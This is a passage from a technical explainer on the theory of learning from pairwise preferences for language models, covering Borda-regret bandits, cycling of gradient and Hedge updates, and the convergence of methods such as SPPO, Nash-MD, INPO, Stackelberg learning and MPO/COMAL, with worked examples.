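They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the order K^(1/3) T^(2/3), so only the logarithm and the constant in the bound could be improved. To halve the average regret per round, the learner needs eight times as many rounds, rather than the four times needed when regret grows as √T. In our three-response cycle, the bound after 10,000 rounds is 0.41 per round, which is uninformative because even the worst choice has a regret of only 0.25. After 10 million rounds the bound is 0.041.

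The slower rate comes from the need to explore. Suppose half the responses are good and half are bad. Good responses beat bad ones 90% of the time, and any two responses from the same half are evenly matched. The exception is one good response that beats the bad ones with probability 0.9 + ε, which gives it the highest Borda score. Comparing good responses with each other will never reveal this, so the learner has to compare good responses with bad ones. Each such comparison adds about 0.2 to its regret, and it needs on the order of K/ε² of them to find the best response. If it skips them, its regret is on the order of ε per round, or εT in total. The adversary can set ε to about (K/T)^(1/3), which makes the regret of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3) in both cases.

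The same example is easy under Dudík and colleagues' definition, where regret depends on how often a rival response would beat the ones the learner chose. No response beats a good one more than half the time, so a learner that only compares good responses has no regret. Under the Borda definition, the learner has to incur regret to find out how its options perform against responses it would never want to show anyone. I think this makes Borda regret a poor target for a language model, which can produce any number of bad responses.

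Dueling-EXP3 explores by picking some responses uniformly at random. For K = 3 and T = 10,000, the recommended setting does this for about 7% of its picks. The exploration becomes cheaper under some extra assumptions:

- **A consistent leader.** If one response's average Borda score up to each round is always at least Δ ahead of the others', comparing random pairs until the leader is clear, and then always choosing it, gives regret of order (K/Δ²) ln T.
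- **Only the better choice counts.** This is reasonable if users see both responses and can ignore the worse one. Hilgendorf proves that regret then falls to order √(KT ln K). The learner can fill one slot with a random opponent, which is what it needs to estimate Borda scores, without being charged for a bad pick.
- **Responses share features.** *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023) describes each comparison with d numerical features. In the adversarial, linear version, regret is of order (d ln K)^(1/3) T^(2/3) up to logarithmic factors, so a large number of responses matters much less. The T^(2/3) remains, and the paper proves that it is unavoidable even when preferences never change.

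### Decisions with several steps

In a conversation, the responses shown now affect what the user asks next. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2026) extends the adversarial Borda setting to such problems by using a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which each action affects which state comes next. The learner plays T episodes of H steps each. At every step it observes one of S states, compares two of K options, sees which one wins, and moves to a new state that may depend on the pair. The adversary chooses the preferences for all episodes in advance, and they can differ between episodes.

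If the learner knows how pairs lead to new states, the best achievable regret is of order

(H³SK)^(1/3) T^(2/3),

up to logarithmic factors, once there are enough episodes for this to be smaller than the maximum possible regret, HT. With H = 1 it reduces to Saha and colleagues' rate. If the pair had no effect on the next state, H³ would become H², so the regret would be smaller by a factor of H^(1/3). For eight-step episodes this is a factor of two.

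The difference comes from the hardest case in the proof, where every comparison that helps identify the best option also sends the learner to bad states for the rest of the episode. Each informative comparison then adds regret proportional to H, where before it added only a constant amount.

The algorithm that achieves this rate makes a uniformly random comparison with a small fixed probability at every state it visits. One such comparison gives an unbiased estimate of all K Borda scores at that state. But the algorithm must solve an optimisation problem over all states in every episode. A second algorithm updates each state separately with a simple formula similar to Hedge's, but the main term of its regret bound is larger by a factor of H^(1/3) K^(2/3). When the transitions between states are unknown, both bounds gain extra terms that grow no faster than √T.

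Tsuchiya and colleagues list several limits. Their results cover only Borda scores, and the problem remains open for von Neumann winners. The learner needs a comparison at every state, but people who rate conversations often compare two whole conversations. The method keeps separate estimates for each state, so the number of states must be manageable. They disclose that they used AI models to improve the first algorithm's regret bound and the lower bound, and that they reviewed the work themselves.

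### Which guarantees apply to a language model?

The link between regret and equilibrium carries over best to language models. It requires only that P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) = 1 and that win rates average over a policy's responses. Both conditions hold however many responses are possible. If training produces a sequence of models with low regret against a fixed judge, picking one of them at random for each answer gives an approximate von Neumann winner. This requires storing many versions of the model. Averaging their weights into one network is not equivalent, because the resulting network's probabilities need not be the average of theirs.

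It is harder to say whether training achieves low regret. Hedge's bound can still be useful for large response sets because it depends on the logarithm of the number of responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models produce), there are 50,000^100 responses of 100 tokens, and the natural logarithm of this number is about 1,082. After 10,000 rounds on one prompt, the bound on the shortfall would be 0.23, which is weak but not meaningless.

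We can do better by starting Hedge from the reference policy instead of from equal probabilities. The same proof then replaces ln K with the rival's KL divergence from the reference policy, so the shortfall against that rival is at most

√(KL(rival ‖ π_ref) / (2T)),

if we set η for that divergence. For rivals with a KL divergence of up to 10, this is 0.022 after 10,000 rounds, however many responses exist. The guarantee is weaker against rivals that behave very differently from the reference policy, but developers usually care less about those.

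A developer training a neural network cannot fully carry out Hedge's update. The update requires the win rate of every response in every round, but the developer can only estimate win rates for a sample of responses. Hedge also changes each response's probability by an exact amount, while adjusting a neural network for one response also changes its probabilities for others. The proof does not account for these errors.

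The bandit guarantees are weaker because they depend on K itself. Saha and colleagues' lower bound shows that Borda regret can grow in proportion to T when there are fewer rounds than responses, so the learner may not improve at all. A developer could make the bounds meaningful by restricting each prompt to, say, eight candidate responses, but the bounds would then cover only rivals that choose from those eight. Shared features could also help if a fixed set of features predicts preferences.

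Sparring Exp4.P's bound is of little use for language models, even if we ignore the algorithm's memory use. A model with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^(16 billion) possible settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 11 billion, so the bound would become informative only after many billions of comparisons. Tsuchiya and colleagues' bounds have a similar problem, since every possible conversation history would be a separate state.

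Some guarantees also depend on whether the adversary can react to the learner. Developers sometimes retrain a preference model on the policy's latest outputs, so the preferences depend on what the learner did earlier. Hedge's bound still holds in that case, but the Borda guarantees of Saha and colleagues and of Tsuchiya and colleagues assume that the adversary fixed the preferences in advance.

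## Why do plain gradient steps circle the equilibrium?

Hedge's guarantee covers the average of all the policies from a training run, but a developer normally releases the last one. A game in which each player chooses a single number shows how far apart the average and the last policy can be. The first player picks x to maximise f(x, y) = xy, and the second picks y to minimise it. The only saddle point is x = y = 0.

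### A game with two numbers

In gradient descent-ascent, each player takes a small step in the direction that improves its own payoff fastest, treating the other's number as fixed. With step size η, the updates are

x_{t+1} = x_t + η y_t and y_{t+1} = y_t − η x_t.

If we square both and add them, the cross terms cancel, and x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + η². Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, players who start at distance 1 are at distance 1.64 after 100 steps.

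The step (ηy, −ηx) is always at right angles to the line from the current point to the solution, so the players move along the tangent of a circle around the solution and end each step outside that circle. The update has eigenvalues 1 ± iη. The imaginary part rotates the players by about 5.7 degrees per step when η = 0.1, so a full lap takes about 63 steps. The eigenvalues have absolute value √(1 + η²), which is greater than 1, so each step also moves the players farther from the solution.

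Smaller steps slow the drift without reversing it. The distance from the equilibrium grows by 37% per lap with η = 0.1 and by 3% with η = 0.01. If the players take turns, so that the second reacts to the first's new number, the distance stays bounded, but they still circle the equilibrium.

The same thing happens with many variables. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, analyze the game xᵀAy, where x and y are lists of numbers and A is a matrix. Each singular value σ of A, which measures how strongly A stretches one direction, gives the gradient update a pair of eigenvalues 1 ± iησ. They study training with safety constraints, where the opponent is a set of penalty weights that increase when the model breaks a constraint.

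The average of the points is closer to the solution than the last point, because points on opposite sides of a lap cancel. After 100 steps with η = 0.1, the average is 0.26 from the solution. But longer runs need smaller steps. After 1,000 steps with the same η, the later laps are so large that the average is more than 1.4 away. If we set η = 1/√T for a run of T steps, the last point is about 1.65 times as far from the solution as the first, while the average is at most 2.65/√T times as far.

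### Multiplicative weights also goes round

Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, found that Hedge moves away from an equilibrium that gives every option some probability, even though its policies are probabilities and can't grow without bound, and it multiplies weights where gradient descent-ascent adds steps. They showed that the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current strategies never falls.

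The proof is short for self-play. Let π° be the von Neumann winner. One Hedge update changes KL(π° ‖ π_t) by

log Z_t − η P(π° ≻ π_t),

where Z_t is the average of exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) over responses y drawn from π_t. If π° gives every response some probability, every response wins exactly half the time against it, so P(π° ≻ π_t) = 1/2. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, and π_t wins half the time against itself, so log Z_t is at least η/2. The change is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if π_t is already π°.

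In our three-response cycle, the divergence from the von Neumann winner (2/7, 1/7, 4/7) to the policy is 0.143 at the uniform start, and Hedge updates never reduce it. With very small steps the divergence stays constant, and the policy follows a closed loop on which A's probability varies between about 10% and 55% and C's between 31% and 81%. When C's probability is highest, a rival that always gives B wins 61% of comparisons. With η = 0.03, each loop takes roughly 2,000 rounds, so the policy completes about five loops in 10,000 rounds. Hedge's regret bound still guarantees that the average policy over those 10,000 rounds wins at least 49.26% of comparisons against any rival.

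Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that this looping occurs for a whole family of learning rules, including Hedge, in the limit of infinitely small steps. Almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, even if the two players use different rules from the family.

With steps of a fixed size, the loop widens. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* shows that, however small the step size is, the strategies of learners that see exact payoffs approach the edge of the strategy set, where some option has probability zero. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that learners that see only sampled play concentrate on deterministic strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, such a learner would be playing one option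 almost exclusively at any given time, although the equilibrium plays each a third of the time.

The circling depends on the equilibrium being mixed. If one response beats every other, Hedge with small enough steps converges to it, and the last policy is at least as good as the average. Swamy and colleagues show that the average policy's error then also shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T up to logarithmic factors, provided that the winner's lead over each rival is larger than any lead among the rivals. Circling is therefore a practical problem to the extent that preferences among the best responses are cyclic, which is hard to measure for human judges.

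### SPO and SPPO

The simplest remedy is to accept the circling and use the average. SPO (Self-Play Preference Optimization) is the algorithm that Swamy and colleagues built on this idea. Its theoretical form is the self-play scheme from the last section, which works with any no-regret learner, and its output is the mixture of all the policies. For tasks with H steps and |A| possible actions per step, they prove that the mixture's error after T rounds is at most

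8H √(ln |A| / T),

on a scale where always winning counts as 1 and always losing as −1. If we treat each token as an action, with 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, it would take about 700 million rounds to bring this below 0.1. This bound is for a version that uses Hedge at every step, so with a single decision per prompt it is the algorithm we have already seen.

The practical version is much simpler. It keeps a queue of the last 10 to 100 attempts at a task and rewards each new attempt with its win rate against the queue. It spreads that reward evenly over the attempt's steps and passes the result to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It then returns the single policy that does best on validation data, so the theorem about the mixture doesn't cover the returned policy. The queue works only when every attempt is at the same task. When prompts differ, the learner has to generate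 several responses to each prompt and compare them with each other.

One experiment happens to show the circling clearly. A simulated four-legged robot walked on a plane, and the judge preferred an attempt if it finished further from the centre than its rival and up to 45 degrees further round the circle. The best mixture of policies spreads its finishing points evenly over all directions. During training, the robot's finishing point swept round in full circles. Together the policies covered every direction, but each one alone would have been easy to beat.

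SPPO, which Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, adapts Hedge to language models. It starts from the fine-tuned model and aims at the update

log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = η P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z_t.

A language model cannot apply this directly, because Z_t is a sum over all possible responses. SPPO replaces log Z_t with η/2 and trains the network to match the result approximately. Each round goes as follows:

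1. The current model π_t writes K responses to each prompt.
2. A preference model compares all the pairs, and each response's average win rate becomes the estimate P̂(y).
3. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of [log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η(P̂(y) − 1/2)]².

A response that wins more than half the time becomes more likely, one that wins less than half becomes less likely, and one that wins exactly half keeps its probability. Wu and colleagues justify the constant with a simple model of random preferences, but a more general argument supports it for small η. A policy always wins half the time against itself, so by Hoeffding's lemma log Z_t lies between η/2 and η/2 + η²/8.

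DPO and IPO instead cancel Z_t by taking the difference between two responses, but this controls only the gap between the winner and the loser. If a and b are the log-probability ratios of the winner and loser, divided by η, then for a pair with a clear winner, IPO's loss is (a − b − 1)², while SPPO's is (a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)². If training makes both responses less likely, with a = −1 and b = −2, IPO's loss is zero and SPPO's is 4.5. Wu and colleagues consider this difference important when there are few pairs per prompt, and point to earlier findings that DPO can lower the loser's probability while barely changing the winner's.

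They prove that the duality gap of the mixture of all T policies shrinks in proportion to 1/√T if η is also proportional to 1/√T. The proof assumes that the network can fit the update exactly, and it uses the true Z_t rather than the constant. As with SPO, the proof covers the mixture, but they tested single policies.

### What an average of language models costs

Zhou and colleagues call averaging prohibitive for large models because a developer would have to store and run every past version. For a rival with a KL divergence of 10 from the starting model, Hedge's bound on the shortfall from a 50% win rate is √(10/(2T)), so guaranteeing at least 45% takes 2,000 rounds. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up about 14 gigabytes, so storing one version per round would take about 28 terabytes. With only three versions, the bound is 1.29, which guarantees nothing.

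Serving the mixture is awkward too. If the system picks one version at random for each answer, it runs only one model at a time, but all 2,000 must be ready. Averaging the versions' next-token probabilities would require running every version on every token. A plain average would also be wrong, because versions more likely to have written the answer so far should count for more. A developer could train one new model to imitate the mixture, but any imitation errors would weaken the guarantee. Problems like these are why later work such as *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) looks for algorithms whose final policy is itself close to equilibrium.

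### Making the last policy equal the average

*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents a simple way to convert a guarantee about the average policy into one about the last policy. Its reduction, A2L, runs an ordinary learning algorithm in the background. When the algorithm proposes a policy π_t, the player uses π̄_t, the average of all the proposals so far, so the last policy played is the average of all the proposals.

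The difficulty is that the learning algorithm needs to know how responses would have done against the opponent's latest proposal, which nobody played. Because win rates are averages, subtraction can recover this:

P(y ≻ π_t) = t × P(y ≻ π̄_t) − [P(y ≻ π_1) + … + P(y ≻ π_{t−1})].

Suppose the first proposal is "always A" and the second is "always C". In round 2 both sides play A and C half the time each, and B wins 40% of comparisons against that mixture. B won 10% against A in round 1, so its win rate against C is 2 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.7, which matches the table. The learning algorithm receives the same numbers as in ordinary play, so it makes the same proposals, and their average has the same guarantee.

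The reduction has three conditions:

- **Linear payoffs.** Each player's payoff must be linear in its own strategy and in the opponents' joint strategy. The plain preference game qualifies, but the regularised game doesn't, because the KL penalty isn't linear.
- **Every player uses it.** Otherwise the subtraction gives the wrong answer. Self-play meets this condition automatically.
- **Full feedback.** Each player must see the payoff of every option, including those it didn't choose.

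Cai and colleagues apply the reduction to a variant of Hedge that counts the most recent payoffs twice. They show that when each of two players has K options, neither can gain more than (4 ln K)/T by deviating in round T. With three responses and 10,000 rounds, that is 0.00044. The bound holds in every round, so T need not be chosen in advance. This is stronger than guaranteeing a good policy in a single chosen round T, which we could do easily by running any no-regret algorithm for T − 1 rounds and playing its average in round T.

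When players see only the payoff of the option they chose, they have to estimate the rest. The subtraction multiplies estimation error by t, so the estimates must become more accurate as training goes on. The bandit version therefore repeats round t a number of times proportional to K t⁴, where K is the number of responses. With three responses and the paper's confidence setting δ at 0.01, the tenth policy alone needs about 138,000 comparisons. After T comparisons, the gap shrinks as T^(−1/5), up to logarithmic factors, so halving it takes 32 times as many comparisons.

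For a language model, the reduction still requires averaging, but during training instead of at deployment. A player that stores its strategy as a table can update the average with simple arithmetic, but a neural network would have to represent the mixture of all its predecessors in every round. This is the same problem that made the average resource-intensive before the reduction.

### Letting one policy answer the other

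The other approach is to change the game so that the opponent has a stable target. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) do this in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm moves before another. A leader π gives a response y to the prompt. A follower ω then sees both the prompt and y, and gives a response y' that is meant to beat it. The objective is

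max over π of min over ω of E[P(y ≻ y')] + β_F KL(ω ‖ ω_ref) − β_L KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E averages over prompts and both players' responses, and each player has its own reference policy and penalty weight. The solution is unique if both weights are positive and π_ref gives every response some probability.

Unlike the regularised game's saddle point, this solution has an explicit formula. The follower's task for each y is an ordinary RLHF problem in which the reward is the chance of beating y, so its best policy is

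ω(y' | y) ∝ ω_ref(y' | y) exp(P(y' ≻ y)/β_F).

The leader's policy π doesn't appear in this formula. Each response y therefore has a fixed score, which is its win rate against the follower's reply plus the follower's penalty, and the leader faces an ordinary RLHF problem with that score as the reward. (The published proof leaves the follower's penalty out of the score, but the solution is unique either way.)

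Without penalties, the leader chooses the response whose worst matchup is least bad. In our cycle this is A, which wins 40% of the time against C, whereas the von Neumann winner plays C most often and guarantees 50%. The two solutions differ because the follower sees the leader's actual response. If it saw only the leader's probabilities, the leader could guarantee 50% by playing the von Neumann winner, by the minimax theorem. When one response beats every other, the two solutions are the same.

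Pásztor and colleagues present the deterministic answer as an advantage where users need consistency, but it can also be unstable. In their example of a cycle, the leader always gives the favourite response of the largest of three types of people. If two types are almost equally common, a small change in their shares switches the leader from one response to another. Munos and colleagues criticise reward maximisation for the same instability.

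The training algorithm, StackelbergGDA, is gradient descent-ascent with two step sizes:

π_{t+1} = π_t + η_L × (gradient of the objective with respect to π)

ω_{t+1} = ω_t − η_F × (gradient of the objective with respect to ω)

After each step, the algorithm projects both players' results back onto valid probabilities. The follower's step size η_F is larger than the leader's, η_L, so the follower can adapt before the leader has moved far. For language models, one network plays both roles. As the follower, it sees the prompt, the first answer and an instruction to improve that answer. A single network can't easily learn at two different rates, so the ratio η_F/η_L becomes a weight on the follower's part of the loss. Of the values tested (1, 5 and 10), 5 worked best.

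Unequal speeds alone would not stop the spiral. In the game f(x, y) = xy, two different step sizes give eigenvalues of size √(1 + η_L η_F), which is greater than 1. The change to a game with a leader and a follower probably matters more. In ordinary self-play, the best reply changes with the policy, but here the best reply to A is C whatever the leader's probabilities are, so the follower can learn it once. The proven guarantee covers only the average of the policies, which reaches an error of ε after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². Pásztor and colleagues leave open whether the final policies converge, and the guarantee doesn't cover a shared neural network.

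The follower is also useful after training. If a user rejects the leader's answer, the system can pass that answer to the follower for another attempt. Suppose the user comes from the earlier population, split equally between the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and belongs to the first group, so they want A. Independent samples from the von Neumann winner include A 56% of the time after two attempts and 70% after three. If the leader starts at random and the follower makes the later attempts, the chances are 67% and 100%, because each attempt gives a different response in the cycle.

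This works only if the user can recognise a good answer and stop there. The majority prefers each reply in the sequence to the one before it, but the third reply is the original answer again.

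## How does a penalty towards a reference policy make the last policy converge?

Players circle in the plain preference game because every response in a von Neumann winner's mixture does equally well against that winner. A player who has drifted to the wrong proportions therefore gains nothing against the winner by going back. The KL penalty in the regularised game removes this indifference by giving each player exactly one best reply to any opponent.

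Because the penalty leaves only one best reply to each opponent, the regularised game also has only one saddle point. In any constant-sum game, combining the first player's strategy from one saddle point with the second player's from another gives a saddle point too. If two different policies solved the game, both would be best replies to the same opponent, which the penalty rules out.

### The inward pull

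We can see the pull by adding a penalty to the game with two numbers. Squares play the role of the KL divergence here:

f(x, y) = xy − (β/2)x² + (β/2)y².

The gradient updates become

x_{t+1} = (1 − ηβ)x_t + ηy_t and y_{t+1} = (1 − ηβ)y_t − ηx_t.

Each step now multiplies the distance from the solution by √((1 − ηβ)² + η²). With β = 0.5 and η = 0.1, players who start at distance 1 are at distance 0.01 after 100 steps, compared with 1.64 without the penalty. The distance shrinks only if the step size η is less than 2β/(1 + β²). With β = 0.01 this limit is about 0.02, so players who take steps of 0.1 still spiral outwards.

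This penalty happens to pull the players towards the solution, which a developer doesn't know in advance. If it pulls them towards x = y = 1, the players with β = 0.5 still stop circling, but they settle at x = 0.6 and y = −0.2, which is not the solution.

The same two effects appear in the preference game. Call the regularised solution π_β. If the policy follows the gradient of the regularised game in very small Hedge-style steps, its divergence KL(π_β ‖ π_t) falls at the rate

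β × [KL(π_β ‖ π_t) + KL(π_t ‖ π_β)].

The preferences cancel in this formula because P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) = 1. They move the policy around the solution, but only the penalty brings it closer.

### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD for the regularised game. "MD" stands for mirror descent, the family of gradient methods that measure the length of a step by a divergence such as KL. Hedge is the best-known member. Each round of Nash-MD has three steps:

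1. Form a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) π_ref(y)^(ηβ).
2. Find each response's win rate against this mixture, P(y ≻ π_mix).
3. Take a Hedge step from the mixture, π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_mix)).

In our three-response cycle with a uniform reference, β = 0.1 and η = 1, suppose the current policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.600, 0.100 and 0.300. The mixture is slightly more even, at 0.576, 0.115 and 0.309. Against the mixture, A wins 51.5% of comparisons, B 33.1% and C 53.5%. The Hedge step then gives 0.584, 0.097 and 0.319. A's probability has fallen and C's has risen, both towards their values in the regularised solution, (0.434, 0.148, 0.418).

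Ordinary mirror descent on the regularised game starts from the same mixture but plays against the current policy π_t. Munos and colleagues changed the opponent, and proved in their Theorem 1 that

KL(π_β ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π_β ‖ π_t) + 2η².

Mixing in the reference shrinks the divergence by a fraction ηβ, while the Hedge step can increase it by an amount of order η². With a fixed step size, the two effects balance when the divergence is 2η/β, and the theorem does not guarantee that it shrinks further.

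Nash-MD leaves a residual error, but it is far smaller than the bound. In our example, Nash-MD settles at (0.448, 0.141, 0.411) instead of (0.434, 0.148, 0.418). The remaining divergence is about 0.0005, while the bound is 20. The error arises because the final policy is a best reply to the mixture, which differs slightly from the policy. Smaller steps reduce the error by bringing the mixture closer to the policy, but they also slow progress.

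A step size that falls over time removes the error altogether. With η_t = 2/(β(t + 2)), the theorem gives

KL(π_β ‖ π_T) ≤ 8/(β²(T + 1)).

The first opponent is then the reference policy, whose weight in the mixture falls to only 2% by round 98. The bound applies to the last policy, so the developer can discard the earlier ones. The bound shrinks slowly when the penalty is weak. With β = 0.1, the bound on the divergence takes about 80,000 rounds to fall below 0.01.

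When Munos and colleagues wrote, the comparable convergence rate for ordinary mirror descent depended on the smallest probability in the reference policy, which is extremely small for a language model. Nash-MD's bound doesn't depend on this probability. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) later proved a bound for ordinary mirror descent that doesn't either. If η is at most β/(β² + 0.5), every update multiplies the bound on the divergence by 1 − ηβ/2, and there is no residual error. In our example with β = 0.1, this gets the divergence below 0.01 in about 220 updates. Playing against the mixture therefore no longer looks necessary for convergence, at least when updates are exact.

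### INPO

Both versions need the win rate of every response, and estimating it as SPPO does takes many calls to the judge. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, found a loss that carries out the ordinary mirror descent update without estimating win rates. Their algorithm, INPO, draws pairs of responses from the current policy π_t, asks the judge which one won, and minimises the average of

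[log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − ηβ log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) − (1 − ηβ) log(π_t(y_w)/π_t(y_l)) − η/2]².

The first three terms measure how much more the new policy favors the winner over the loser than the geometric mixture does. In the exact update, this change equals η times the difference between the two responses' win rates. The loss replaces that product with the constant η/2.

The first round of our example, where π_t and π_ref are both uniform, shows why a constant is enough. Each time A beats B, the loss pulls log(π(A)/π(B)) towards η/2, and each time B wins, it pulls towards −η/2. A wins 90% of the time, so the average pull is towards 0.4η. The other comparisons pull log(π(B)/π(C)) towards 0.2η and log(π(C)/π(A)) towards 0.1η. No policy can satisfy all three, because these log-ratios must add up to zero and the targets add up to 0.7η. Fitting all the comparisons at once under a squared loss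 gives log-ratios of 0.167η, −0.033η and −0.133η, which are exactly η times the differences between the win rates of A, B and C (0.600, 0.433 and 0.467).

The argument requires both responses to be independent draws from π_t. In their language-model experiments, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues followed INPO in sampling five responses per prompt and training on the best and worst, so the equivalence does not hold exactly there.

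INPO outputs its last policy, but its original guarantee, from July 2024, is for the average policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average policy's duality gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Zhou and colleagues credit INPO with a last-iterate rate of 1/T, but the July 2024 theorem does not establish that rate. The bound from *COMAL* covers INPO's last policy, provided that INPO minimises its loss exactly in every round.

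The July 2024 proof also assumes that the policy stays near the reference during training, with |log(π(y)/π_ref(y))| never exceeding some constant B for any response. Zhou and colleagues object that nobody verified this assumption and that doing so isn't straightforward. It does hold for exact updates that start from the reference, as long as ηβ is at most 1, because each response's log-ratio is then a weighted average of past win rates divided by β, plus a shared constant. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so B = 1/β is enough. With β = 0.1, this bound still allows a response to become about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference.

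The objection still holds for actual language models, because neural networks lack this protection. Training one on a sample of pairs can change the probabilities of responses that never appeared in the sample.

### The wrong destination

All these results concern the regularised solution, which lacks the von Neumann winner's 50% guarantee. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues ran several methods on a cycle in which b beats a and c beats b 90% of the time, and a beats c 80% of the time. The von Neumann winner gives a, b and c with probabilities 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. INPO converged, but to a different policy. SPPO and repeated rounds of IPO kept cycling. Each round of DPO trained the policy to give the current favourite almost every time, and the next comparisons then favoured the response that beats it, so the policy kept jumping from one response to another.

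A smaller β moves the regularised solution towards the von Neumann winner but slows convergence. With β = 0.1 and the largest step size that the *COMAL* theorem allows, cutting the bound on the divergence by a factor of 100 takes about 470 updates. With β = 0.01, it takes about 46,000. The number of updates grows roughly as 1/β² because a smaller β both weakens the pull and requires smaller steps.

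### Moving the reference

MPO and COMAL keep β fixed and update the reference policy instead. Both solve the regularised game, make the solution the new reference policy, and repeat. If the reference policy is already a von Neumann winner that gives every response some probability, neither player gains by deviating from it, so it stops changing.

In the game with two numbers, with β = 0.5 and a penalty centred on x = y = 1, the players settled at (0.6, −0.2). If we centre the next penalty on that point, they settle closer to zero. Each such move multiplies their distance from zero by β/√(1 + β²), which is 0.45 here, so ten moves reduce it by a factor of about 3,000. A stronger penalty makes each game easier to solve, but the distance shrinks less per move. With β = 2, each move multiplies it by 0.89.

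In our three-response cycle, with β = 0.1 and a uniform first reference, exact solutions give:

| Games solved | A | B | C | KL from the von Neumann winner | Best single response against the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.143 | A wins 60.0% |
| 1 | 0.434 | 0.148 | 0.418 | 0.054 | A wins 51.7% |
| 2 | 0.384 | 0.093 | 0.523 | 0.027 | C wins 52.0% |
| 4 | 0.261 | 0.113 | 0.625 | 0.007 | B wins 52.1% |
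| 8 | 0.292 | 0.149 | 0.559 | 0.0003 | A wins 50.4% |

After the first game, the divergence roughly halves with each game. The policy still circles the winner, but in a shrinking spiral. The best rival's win rate doesn't fall every time, so stopping after four games would give a policy that is closer to the winner than after one game, but slightly easier to beat.

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO) calls the reference policy a magnet. Its inner updates penalise distance from both the magnet and the previous policy. For a fixed magnet and small enough η, each update multiplies the bound on the divergence from the regularised solution by 1/(1 + ηβ). The paper proves that each new magnet is strictly closer to the set of von Neumann winners than the last, unless the last was already in that set, and that the sequence of magnets converges. It gives no rate for this convergence, so we can't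 tell how many magnets are needed for a given accuracy.

COMAL's theorem is similar. The divergence from the winner never rises when the reference changes, whatever positive β the developer picks for that game, and the policies converge to a von Neumann winner, though the theorem again gives no rate. It assumes that every game is solved exactly and that some von Neumann winner gives positive probability to every response the starting model can produce. Each of those responses would then have to win exactly half the time against that winner, so the second assumption fails if the model can produce even one response, such as gibberish, that loses more often. MPO's statement only requires the first reference to give every response some probability.

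In practice it is hard to tell when a policy has solved the current game. MPO replaces its magnet after a preset number of updates, and an extra theorem covers games that are solved only approximately. In their language-model run, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues replaced the reference at the start of the third pass through the prompts, when improvement had stalled.

More importantly, MPO's practical version saves memory by using the magnet as the opponent too, and replaces both at the same time. Between replacements the opponent is frozen, and the policy's best reply is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π_ref)/β), which is a Hedge update with step size 1/β. Stopping training early gives the same update with a smaller step. Since Hedge moves away from a winner that mixes all the responses, the convergence theorem doesn't apply to this version.

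Moving the reference also makes the penalty less protective. In each game, the penalty keeps the policy near the previous solution, but nothing keeps it near the original model, where the judge's estimates are most reliable.

### Faster when preferences resemble scores

The bounds so far are the same whether preferences are strongly cyclic or almost follow a single score. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) gives a bound for the regularised game that depends on how closely preferences follow a single score. The preference margins, P(y ≻ y') − 1/2, are approximated as closely as possible by differences of scores, s(y) − s(y'). Let d be the largest remaining error, divided by β. If scores reproduce the margins perfectly, d is zero and the solution of the game is the ordinary RLHF policy for those scores.

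We can bound d by adding margins around a cycle. If scores fit perfectly, the margins of y over y', y' over y'' and y'' over y add up to zero. If T is the largest such total, d is always between T/(3β) and T/β. In our example, T = 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. Scores can spread this error evenly over the three pairs, so d = T/(3β) = 0.233/β.

In each round of their algorithm, the opponent plays its exact best reply to the current policy. The policy then takes a mirror descent step against that reply. For any η up to 1/d², the last policy satisfies

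KL(π_β ‖ π_t) ≤ KL(π_β ‖ π_ref)/(1 + η)^t.

With β = 0.1, d is 2.33, and the bound falls by a factor of 100 in 28 rounds. If we set the step size by the largest margin, 0.4, as earlier analyses did, the same drop takes 76 rounds.

The improvement is larger when preferences are close to a score model. In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% and A beats C 88%. Win rates are a curved function of scores, so d isn't zero, but with β = 0.1 it is only 0.27. When d is below 1, the method no longer needs a penalty for moving away from the previous policy, and the two players can simply play best replies to each other. Koriyama and Liang prove that each round then multiplies the distance from the solution by at most d², which is about 0.07 here. They measure distance in total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

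The fast rate is harder to achieve in practice when d is above 1. The developer must know d to choose the best step size. Finding d exactly is hard over a large set of responses, although the cycle totals give it to within a factor of three. The update also starts from a geometric mixture, as in Nash-MD, and sampling exactly from such a mixture is difficult for a language model. Koriyama and Liang believe that some penalty of this kind is unavoidable for fast last-iterate convergence with general preferences.

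### The guarantees compared

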